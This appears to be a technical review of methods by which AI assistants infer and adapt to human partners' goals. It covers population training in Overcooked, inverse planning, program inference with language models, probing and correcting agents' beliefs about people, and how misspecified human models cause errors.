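People are more likely to have good policies than bad ones, but a person who has a bad policy keeps it. Suppose 27% of commuters usually take route A, the rest usually take route B, and each commuter takes the other route one day in ten. The probability that a commuter will take A is 0.32 before any observation, 0.72 after one observed day on A, and 0.90 after four.

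There are too many possible policies in a simulated kitchen to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that receives 1,000 random numbers along with the situation. Each set of numbers makes the network play differently, and training rewards both high scores and variety. They describe the result as essentially an infinite population. With their settings, training took about 50 million steps of simulated play per kitchen. It used no human data, but the designer had to supply the reward. A second network then learned from 50,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

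The researchers tested these predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of real people in three kitchens. Within a single game of about three minutes, the second network predicted people nearly as well as a model cloned from other games in the same kitchen. The usual rule did no better than chance, partly because people stood still most of the time. It did better when the steps where people stood still were excluded, but still worse than the other two. The cloned model had learned from only six to eight games per kitchen, so the new method saved roughly 20 minutes of recorded play in each. That saving is small for a cooking game but would matter more in tasks where recordings are hard to get.

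Assistants trained with partners from this distribution consistently outscored those trained with the usual rule and came close to one trained with a cloned human. They all played with a proxy human rather than real people. Giving the assistants a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, even though those actions had been very useful for prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are hard to train.

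Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, used the same assumption to make better use of human data. Normally, a network that learns to imitate people starts with random weights and must learn the basics of cooking from the recordings. Yang and colleagues started with the weights of an agent that had learned to cook by self-play in many generated kitchens. They then trained the network on 20 games, each from a different kitchen, played by a simulated person.

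In five test kitchens, the network that started from random weights never delivered a soup, while the one with the head start scored much closer to the simulated person. The two had almost the same prediction error because waiting was the most common action, and a network can predict fairly well by assigning it a high probability. Assistants trained with the head-start networks scored highest with the simulated person in almost all five kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. The assistant trained with the network that started from random weights did worse than one trained by self-play. The main experiment used only one amount of data, so it doesn't show how many games of data the head start could replace.

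The failed imitator also shows that the 2019 study depended on its researchers' design work. Carroll and colleagues' cloned models learned from a few games partly because the researchers had designed a 66-number summary of the kitchen. Yang and colleagues gave their networks the full grid, which takes 910 numbers, because designing a summary that suited every kitchen would have been very hard.

### What a little human data adds

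*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated and human data with real players. Its method, GAMMA, trains a network to compress a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style, and to reproduce the player's actions from them. New numbers produce new partners, including some whose style falls between recorded styles. The assisting agent practises with a different partner in each episode.

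The recordings can come from a simulated population, from people, or from both. To combine them, the researchers trained the network on 100,000 simulated games, adjusted it with human games, and then drew partners from around the average of the human players' numbers.

Eighty people played one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has the same basic layout but allows onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives average scores with people.

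| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA with human data only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA with MEP population and human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

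In the harder kitchen, agents that practiced with a cloned human scored higher than agents that practiced with any of the three original populations. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite in simpler kitchens. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, and GAMMA could not add a strategy missing from its recordings. Liang and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play had eight self-play agents instead of 32, which probably lowered its scores.

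Human data mattered less once GAMMA made better use of the simulated games. With the MEP population alone, GAMMA scored 88.3 in the harder kitchen, slightly more than the agent that practised with a cloned human. Adding human data raised GAMMA's score by 4.8 points, which could be chance given standard errors of 2.5 and 3.2. Its lead over the agent that practised with a cloned human was then not significant (p = 0.43). In Counter Circuit, human data raised GAMMA's score by 10 points, which is more convincing evidence that it helps.

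The experiments used little human data. The paper gives two different counts for the harder kitchen, 11 games and 38, but even 38 games amount to less than 40 minutes of play. Each assisting agent needed 100 to 150 million simulated steps, or about a day of training. The main experiments used about 3,600 hours on graphics processors.

### The price of planning for every hypothesis

An explicit partner model doesn't need to practice with simulated partners, but it has to plan for every goal on its list. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, searches for the most efficient plan after each possible action under each goal. With ten goals and six possible actions at each of 20 steps, this could take 1,200 searches.

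An observer can plan in advance or as it goes along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two in their 2020 study of people who plan only part of the way. Their method plans as it goes, while the standard Bayesian method computes a full policy for every goal before the person moves. Times are in seconds, and the last two columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first when the person was halfway through their actions.

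| Task | Goals | As it goes: start, then per step | In advance: start, then per step | Correct, as it goes | Correct, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 13.0, then 1.80 | 2.2, then 0.00 | 56% | 42% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 3.3, then 0.70 | 3,326, then 0.12 | 74% | 33% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 20.8, then 2.46 | 687, then 0.27 | 84% | 49% |
| Detecting cyberattacks | 20 | 375, then 6.60 | 18,038, then 0.75 | 87% | 5% |

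Planning in advance resembles training with a population, because a large initial computation leaves little to compute at each later step. In the spelling task, its total computation would fall below the other method's at about the fifteenth tower. In the taxi task, which has only 125 possible situations, it needed less computation from the start and was more accurate by the three-quarter mark. In the larger tasks, it often ran out of computing time before finding good policies, so its accuracy was poor despite the heavy computation. Even the faster method took several seconds per step in two of the four tasks, which is too slow for a game like Overcooked.

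Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, express the cost of exact inference as

$$\text{cost}\;\propto\;G\times B\times T$$

where $G$ is the number of goals, $B$ is the amount of planning allowed at each step and $T$ is the number of steps. Doubling the number of goals only doubles the cost, but the number of goals can grow very quickly. In their version of the spelling task, nine to eleven lettered blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

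Allowing for uncertain beliefs multiplies the number of hypotheses again. Ying and colleagues tested a model on players looking for a hidden key, and it considers ten possible starting beliefs when there are three boxes. The same scheme gives 220 for ten boxes, and the model has to combine each of them with every possible goal.

Modeling beliefs about beliefs takes even more computation. If a cook considers ten hypotheses about a partner, and each includes ten hypotheses the partner might hold about the cook, there are 100 combinations, and a third level makes 1,000. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, cite exponential growth with several agents as the reason inverse planning does not scale. Bayesian Delegation stops the regress by assuming that all the cooks draw the same conclusions from the same events. Choudhury and colleagues' theory-of-mind learner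 stops it by assuming that the driver already knows the robot's plan. These assumptions save a lot of computation but can be wrong about real people.

Another way to save computation is to consider only a few plausible goals. Suppose someone has stacked the letters "ink", and an observer guesses that the word will be "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes a poor explanation, because they would have to move the "t" to reach the "p". Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues' method generates possible goals by completing the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those under which the person's actions make little sense.

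With 800 possible words, ten steps and a planning budget of 100, exact inference takes up to 800,000 units of planning. Proposing two new words at each step and keeping the best two takes at most about 13,000. This method was about as accurate as exact inference and matched the guesses of 100 participants slightly better, with an overlap of 0.35 against 0.31 for exact inference and 0.44 between two halves of the participants. But the reduction in planning depends on good proposals. When the method completed a tower chosen without regard to the latest move, the average probability it gave to the true word fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

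### Inferring a program instead of a goal

People often follow routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and an observer can predict these actions without knowing where anyone is going. ROTE, a method from Jha, Huang and colleagues, therefore replaces the list of goals with a set of short computer programs. A language model reads a record of what someone has done and writes many programs that might have produced it. Bayes' rule weights these programs as it weights goals in inverse planning. The action a program predicts gets probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share $\varepsilon$. With six actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and equal priors, a program that is right on all 20 observed steps is about 2,000 times as likely as one that is wrong on two of them.

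The researchers had ten people act out ten simple routines in a grid world. From 20 observed steps, ROTE predicted their next actions more accurately than a network trained on 900 recordings of scripted agents, and more accurately than an inverse planner that used a language model to propose goals and beliefs. It was about as accurate as 25 people who made the same predictions. ROTE took longer than the trained network to make a single prediction because it first had to write the programs. Running a finished program takes almost no computation, so ROTE's speed advantage over other methods that use language models grew with each further step. The programs could also predict actions in a new layout without further observation, though less accurately.

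This is the best recent evidence that a system can learn about a stranger quickly without planning for every goal. But participants who act out set routines are especially easy to describe as programs, and people were still better than ROTE at predicting behavior in goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE has only made predictions, so nobody knows whether those predictions would improve an assistant's help. ROTE needs no hand-written list of goals because it relies on the general knowledge of a language model, which was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

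### The four costs side by side

The table gives the main figures for seven methods. Practice figures are for one kitchen.

| Method | Simulated practice | Human data | Observations of the new partner | Written knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play (Strouse and colleagues) | 32 billion steps for the partners alone | None | Not measured separately | Simulator and reward |
| Practice with a cloned human (Carroll and colleagues) | Needed for the assistant | 6–8 games per kitchen | Not measured separately | Simulator, reward and a 66-number summary |
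| GAMMA with human data (Liang and colleagues) | 100–150 million steps for the assistant, plus a population | 11 or 38 games in the harder kitchen | Not measured separately | Simulator and reward |
| Boltzmann policy distribution (Laidlaw and Dragan) | About 50 million steps, plus the assistant's training | None | Under one game, for prediction | Simulator, reward and β |
| Bayesian Delegation (Wang and colleagues) | None | Only judgements used to set β | A few steps, for inference | Kitchen model, sub-tasks and planner |
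| Planning as it goes (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | None | None | A quarter of the actions, for 53–78% correct | World model, 3–20 goals and planner |
| ROTE (Jha and colleagues) | None | None from the task | About 20 steps, for prediction | Description of the task, plus a language model |

The approaches also differ in when they need more computation. Fictitious Co-Play has to train again for each new kitchen unless it trains across many kitchens from the start, but it needs almost no extra computation to work with another person. An inverse planner can move to a new kitchen as soon as it has a model of the layout, but it has to plan again for every person it watches. A robot that works in one building can therefore use the same training with many visitors, while a planner is more useful for a robot that visits a different home each day.

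How long each approach must observe a new partner is the hardest requirement to compare, because studies of the explicit methods measure how soon they predict or infer correctly, not how soon they help. For a trained network, the closest measurement comes from Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent, which recovered within the 300 steps left after its partner changed. An assistant that cannot assign its partner's job might take longer.

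## What people can inspect, understand and correct

Writing down a list of goals and a planning rule takes work, but it produces a system that people can inspect. Researchers call this *interpretability*, a word they use for three different abilities. A cook may want to read what a robot believes about her, predict what it will do next, or correct it when it is wrong. A system can offer one without the others. For example, a robot that always fetches plates is easy to predict but has no beliefs about the cook.

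### Reading and correcting an explicit posterior

Suppose a robot is helping someone make a salad, and its display reads "0.8 tomato, 0.2 lettuce". She wants lettuce, so she can see the mistake before the robot reaches for anything and correct it with a button that means "not tomato". The program sets the probability of tomato to zero and rescales the rest, which leaves lettuce at 1. The robot's next action can change immediately, without retraining.

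The same button leads the program to the wrong conclusion if she wants cucumber. The list has only two entries, so ruling out tomato makes the program certain of lettuce. A designer can add an entry for "something else", with a rule that makes every action equally likely under it. If that entry has a probability of 0.05 when she presses the button, the program is no longer certain of lettuce.

| | Tomato | Lettuce | Something else |
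|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, before | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Two goals, after "not tomato" | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| With a spare entry, before | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| With a spare entry, after "not tomato" | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The display now warns her that the list may be incomplete, but it still can't show cucumber.

A probability of zero is also permanent, because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying it by the likelihood of each new piece of evidence. If she pressed the wrong button, nothing she does later can raise the probability that she wants tomato. It is safer to treat the button press as strong evidence. If she would press it 95% of the time when she wanted lettuce and 5% of the time when she wanted tomato, the belief in tomato falls from 0.80 to 0.17, and her later actions can still raise it.

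In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) built a display of this kind for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm infers the person's goal from a known list, using the usual rule with β. A headset draws a path to each likely goal, with colour and transparency that change with the arm's belief. When the arm needs guidance, a wristband squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates on the side where pushing the joystick would be most informative.

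People used the arm while doing another task. With the headset and wristband together, they spent less time watching the arm and taught it their goal in fewer interactions than with either alone. They were also less likely to keep teaching after it had learned the goal. But every version gave people some feedback, so the study is stronger evidence about how to present the arm's belief than about what people gain from seeing it.

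To predict a robot's action, a person sometimes needs to know its rule for choosing actions as well as its belief. Mullen and colleagues' arm chooses the movement with the best average value over all the goals, measuring value by squared distance. It therefore heads for the weighted average of the goals' positions. If the belief is 0.8 tomato and 0.2 lettuce, that is a point one fifth of the way from the tomato to the lettuce, though someone who sees "0.8 tomato" will probably expect the arm to go for the tomato.

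The numbers are also useless if they have no effect on the action. A designer could attach the same display to a robot whose movements come from a separate network. Even if the display were accurate, pressing "not tomato" would change only the display. In Mullen and colleagues' arm, as in Bayesian Delegation, the display would be based on the same belief used to select the action.

Some corrections only require changing a stored fact. Kim, Islam and Goel describe one in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers. Their agent, SAMI, suggests contacts to students on an online degree course at Georgia Tech. In their example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as his current location. When he objects, SAMI traces the error to the step that extracted facts from his post, replaces the entry, and explains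 the change to him. It can do this because its knowledge base has an entry for location.

People also correct robots by pushing them. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people as evidence about the goal. The robot in that experiment followed planned paths and did not learn from the pushes as they happened, so the recordings can't show how well people teach a robot that responds.

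### What researchers can recover from trained networks

A network trained with a partner population has no list of goals that people can read, so researchers examine its internal activity with simple classifiers called *probes*. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, using a game in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. Using activity from the first layer of one agent's network, a probe correctly predicted another agent's final landmark 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

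The probe did worse on the second layer, which is closer to the agent's choice of action. Some of the information it decoded may therefore have played no part in that choice, and Matiisen and colleagues did not test whether any of it did. Under ordinary training, each agent developed a favourite landmark, and one covered the same landmark in 99% of successful games. A probe could seem to detect that agent's intention by always giving the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers probed agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, which removed these preferences.

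To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads from it, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) ran this test on a language model that plays a board game. The model's middle layers held information about whose turn it was, but shifting their activity from "X to move" toward "O to move" did not by itself determine the model's move.

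*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a successful test of the same kind on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers found the internal patterns that mark where the agent plans to go. They added the pattern for "never step here" along a short route, and the pattern for a direction of travel at the start of a longer one. The agent's plan changed accordingly. The puzzles involve no partner, but the result shows that such a test is possible in an agent trained only on reward.

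The most precise result on beliefs about other agents comes from Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences produced by two very simple programs that react to each other. Each program has a hidden state, and an ideal observer would keep a Bayesian belief about each state. Probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly from separate parts of the network's activity.

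The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one program with the belief it would have held after a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced predictions in between, which suggests that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and was not recalling particular cases. But this kind of edit did not work for some of the other processes they tried, and the network only had to predict the programs, not work with them.

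Evidence from agents that act with others mostly concerns simpler facts than mental states. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examined simulated cooks whose networks had to estimate named facts about a teammate before choosing an action. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues had reported in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2022) that such networks perform as well as ordinary ones. When the cooks' estimates were overwritten one at a time, performance dropped only for the direction the teammate was facing. The cooks were therefore coordinating by a physical cue rather than by reading intentions. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues found in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that overwriting an intention can change behaviour in a network designed to allow it, but the intention was that of opponents in a game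 of tag, not partners.

Nobody has yet run this test on ordinary networks that practise with varied partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues read partners' speeds from their agent's memory but did not edit it. They suggest starting a new game with the memory left over from an earlier one, to see whether the agent adapts faster to the same partner. Giving it the memory of a different partner would reveal more. If an agent with the memory of a fast server then told a slow server to serve, that would show that its memory of the partner affected its decisions. That memory would still only concern speed, and nobody has shown that a cooperative agent of this kind holds an editable belief about what its partner intends.

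### What happens when people see or change the agent's rules

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play Overcooked to test whether an agent that people can inspect makes a better partner. Four of the five groups played with an agent controlled by a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that lead to actions. The first group could edit the tree between games. For the second, the program retrained the tree on the person's play and displayed the new version. The third could only look at the tree, and the fourth never saw it. The fifth group played with a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

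Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores. Editing it did help in the more complex of the two kitchens, where cooperation was optional. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than every tree in the simpler kitchen, and in the complex one it beat all except the editable tree.

That result is only weak evidence about trees and networks in general, because the trees performed worse from the start. With simulated partners in the complex kitchen, the tree averaged 171 points and the network 295, while a pair of simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408. Among people who edited the tree, those who already knew decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editor's usability varied widely. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree.

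### Feeling understood

People may understand an agent better without seeing its internal workings. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people made burgers in an Overcooked-style kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In one version, the model regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and used it to adjust the agent's play and messages. The other version lacked this theory-of-mind module. Each person played three games with each version without being told how the versions differed. The study collected usable data from 68 people.

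The module made no significant difference to the team's best score. Among people who could not exchange messages with the agent, the average was 181 points with the module and 177 without it. Among those who could send messages but not receive them, it was 169 with the module and 176 without.

People agreed more strongly that the agent with the module understood them (p < 0.001, d = 0.34) and that they understood it (p < 0.001, d = 0.18). *d* is the difference in standard deviations of the ratings, and 0.2 is the usual threshold for a small effect. The descriptions were internal to the agent, so people must have formed these impressions from its behavior. Many said they watched its actions and had trouble attending to its messages. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and teams with two-way communication scored lowest.

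The agent's design may explain why the scores hardly changed. Hand-written rules controlled ordinary play, and the agent called the language model only to change priorities or deal with something unexpected, so the description of the person could influence only some of the agent's actions. In a test with a scripted teammate, the average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it, but each version played ten games, so the difference could be due to chance.

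When people feel understood by an agent, that is also weak evidence that the agent has a belief about them. People found Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agent adaptive, but it was probably just getting out of their way.

### Choosing control over points

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people control over a partner in Overcooked. They trained a single network with random bonuses and penalties for jobs such as putting onions in the pot. The network received these settings as input, so it learned to behave differently under different settings. In the experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this partner. In one version, players could choose whether to encourage, discourage or stay neutral about the partner doing each of two jobs, delivering dishes and filling pots. The other two versions had fixed settings, which were visible to players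 in one and hidden in the other.

After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher they rated the first two versions than the one with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score.

| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

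Seeing the partner's settings made it more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. They also judged a partner more harshly when it didn't follow settings they had chosen. When they could pick a partner for a final round, most picked the one they could control.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even where other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people will give up points for a predictable partner. The participants may also not have known which settings scored best, since they had nine combinations to choose from and only three practice rounds with the controls in each kitchen.

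These controls change what the agent does without changing any belief it has about the person. They may also make such a belief less necessary. For example, once a cook has assigned the pots to the agent, the agent has much less to work out about what she will do.

A newer experiment, reported in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), varied theory of mind and transparency separately, though not in a kitchen task. In it, 290 people either negotiated a job offer with a language model or dealt with one that had reasons to hide information. The researchers varied five traits of the model, including how far its instructions told it to infer the user's beliefs and intentions (theory of mind) and whether it sometimes displayed its reasoning (transparency). Transparency was especially influential. In 2,000 parallel conversations with simulated users,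 the users' personalities mattered about as much as the model's traits, but with real people the model's traits mattered much more. Simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for people in research on transparency. The effect of transparency may not carry over to a shared kitchen, because a cook, unlike a job candidate, has no deal to improve by seeing the other side's reasoning.

### The missing comparison

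No study has yet compared how well the same people can find and correct a system's wrong beliefs about them when they work with an explicit partner model and with a population-trained network fitted with a probe. Paleja and colleagues come closest, but their trees show how the agent acts and contain no posterior over what the person wants.

A fair comparison would use agents that score equally well before anyone corrects them. Researchers would give each agent a false belief about the person's goal, then record how soon people noticed it, whether they could fix it, and whether the agent's next actions improved. Some goals should be missing from both the explicit model's list and the probe's training data. Both displays could then mislead people, and an explicit model with no entry for "some other goal" might become more confident in a wrong goal with each correction.

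## How each approach fails with real people

An assistant will eventually meet someone who has a goal its designers did not think of. That goal will be missing both from the simulated partners used in training and from an explicit partner model's list of goals, so under either approach the assistant will mistake the person for someone with a different goal.

### Preferences and goals that designers leave out

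In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show how training with simulated partners can fail, using an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato. Cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixed soup is worth nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better way to score. When the researchers trained a Fictitious Co-Play population in this kitchen, every partner learned to cook only onion soup, and the assisting agent learned to fetch only onions. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent adds an onion and ruins it.

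More partners of the same kind would probably not help, since they would all train on the same reward. MEP and TrajDi, which also reward partners for behaving differently, still produced agents with the same fixation on onions.

The researchers' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each simulated partner a private reward of its own:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and $w_j$ measures how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The program draws the weights at random, so one partner might gain 20 points for every tomato it picks up and lose 10 for every onion that goes into a pot. Each partner trains alongside a second cook that pursues the ordinary reward. Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners, kept 18 that differed widely in how often each event occurred, and added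 18 from an MEP population. The assisting agent then practised with this combined group.

The HSP agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while the other three methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers also recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens, who first explored the agents freely and ranked them, then tried to score as high as they could. The table shows the second-stage results for Distant Tomato. The last two rows are average counts for pots that already held some tomatoes.

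| | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with people who preferred onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
| Wrong ingredients the agent added | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes the agent correctly added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Preparing for tomato lovers barely hurt the HSP agent's performance with everyone else. In a kitchen with three pots, it also scored 383 with people, compared with 317 to 324 for the other agents, which rarely used the middle pot. But in Coordination Ring, people ranked the MEP agent above it. The sample was also small, with 12 people per kitchen.

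The method also depends on designers anticipating what partners might care about. Yu and colleagues chose about ten events by hand, and in Distant Tomato the weight for picking up a tomato was 0, 10 or 20, so the population leaned toward tomato lovers from the start. They prove that for any partner with fixed habits, some private reward would produce its behaviour, but that reward might depend on an event that nobody listed, such as leaving a particular pot empty.

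An explicit model can fail in much the same way. Suppose a robot's list of possible goals contains only a tomato, to the person's left, and a lettuce, to the right. The person walks left to fetch a cucumber that lies beyond the tomato. With the numbers from the earlier two-goal calculation and $\beta=1$, the robot is 95% sure after three steps to the left that the person wants the tomato.

The person then walks past the tomato. Each further step leads away from both items on the list, so it has a probability of only 0.27 under either goal. But under Bayes' rule, multiplying both goals' probabilities by 0.27 leaves their ratio unchanged, so the robot stays 95% sure of the tomato however far the person walks.

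The two failures differ most in how easily a designer can repair them. The designer can add the cucumber with one new entry, which the robot can use immediately. To add tomato lovers to a population, the designer has to train new partners and then retrain the assistant, which took 100 million steps in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

### When people do not act as the model expects

A complete list of goals still leads to mistakes if the rule connecting goals to actions is wrong. The simplest error is to set $\beta$ too high. Suppose a person steps the wrong way 27% of the time, as the rule predicts for $\beta=1$, but the robot assumes $\beta=5$. One step then multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If the first step is wrong, the robot assigns the wrong goal a probability above 99%. With $\beta=1$ it would assign 73%, and might wait for another step.

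Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If a person's choice $c$ is worse than the best available choice by an amount $\Delta$, judged by their true goal $\theta^*$, then

$$P(c\mid\theta^*,\beta)\le e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

The likelihood of the true goal therefore shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Setting $\beta$ too low is safer. When the person makes no mistakes, the true goal has the highest likelihood, or ties for it, at any assumed $\beta$, and a low value only makes the robot less confident. So Ghosal and colleagues advise designers to err on the low side.

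Seven people also demonstrated routes through a grid using slippery controls. Estimating $\beta$ from how each person pursued other, known goals gave better inferences than assuming $\beta=1$. However, seven people is a very small sample, and a robot that has just met someone has no earlier behaviour from which to estimate $\beta$.

Adjusting $\beta$ can't fully correct for systematic errors, because it only changes how random the modelled person is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A robot that assumes far-sighted planning with random slips concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person did much more harm than the irrationality itself. A robot that knew the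 type of bias could sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one can do. Theory about this comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. It usually considers many more possibilities than a short list of goals.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the harm can be enormous. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, and whose likeliest actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This person is contrived, with quirks that fall precisely on the actions that happened to be recorded. Hong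 and colleagues also prove a reassuring result:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[D(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward $\hat\theta$. On the right, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ departs from the model $\hat\pi$. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. The result requires strong log-concavity, and $c$ measures how strongly that condition holds. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

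Their measurements support the reassuring result. In tests with simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated the role of chance or had not finished learning the task, the inferred reward improved as the model of them did. Another test used a policy cloned from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The closer the model was to this policy, the more accurate the inferred location of the landing pad was.

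Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors an observer can tolerate when it has unlimited data. If the observer uses the usual rule with $\beta$, the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal behaviour as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. An observer that assumes perfect choices has no such margin for error. They also prove that a wrong $\beta$ does no harm with unlimited data. This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues' warning. Unlimited data would eventually correct an overconfident robot, but a robot that helps a stranger has to act after a few steps.

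In the same paper, they expected small errors in the model's other assumptions to do only small harm. They later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that the harm can be large. If an observer is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward can rank policies in an order almost unrelated to their order under the true reward.

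The discount $\gamma$ shows how this can happen. Take any reward $R$, give every situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and define

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. For someone with discount $\gamma$, the added terms cancel from step to step, so $R$ and $R'$ produce identical behaviour and an observer cannot tell them apart. But if the observer assumes 0.99 and the person's discount is really 0.98, the terms leave $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ behind at every step. With $\Phi$ at 1,000 in some situation, that is 10 points for each step into it, or half the value of a soup. Since nothing limits $\Phi$, the leftovers can swamp everything the person cares about.

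This worst-case result shows that some reward would mislead the observer, not that ordinary ones do. Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two sets of reward numbers can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. An assistant with a short list of sensible goals may avoid the problem entirely, since the list need not contain any of these strange rewards, but it has to include what the person really wants.

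Simulated partners can misrepresent human behaviour too, as the nearly perfect builder in Laidlaw and colleagues' study did. Cloning real people does not fully solve this. Yu and colleagues measured what share of the cooking and deliveries each player did, and found that the cloned players from Carroll and colleagues' study covered only part of the range seen in the recorded people.

### Models that expect mistakes

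One answer is to describe people's mistakes more realistically. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier model of people who plan only part of the way. Its simulated person can plan too few steps ahead, carry out an action they did not intend, or briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters "paer".

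In one animation, a player wants a red gem behind two locked doors. The player opens the first door with their only key, without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. People recognised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. The new model made the same inference. Inference with the usual $\beta$ rule shifted away from the red gem at that moment and toward a yellow one, because only the yellow gem was still within reach. A robot using that rule might have brought the wrong gem just when the player needed help.

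Across 16 such animations, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. It beat the usual rule whenever the player had planned badly, but did slightly worse when the player had only made slips.

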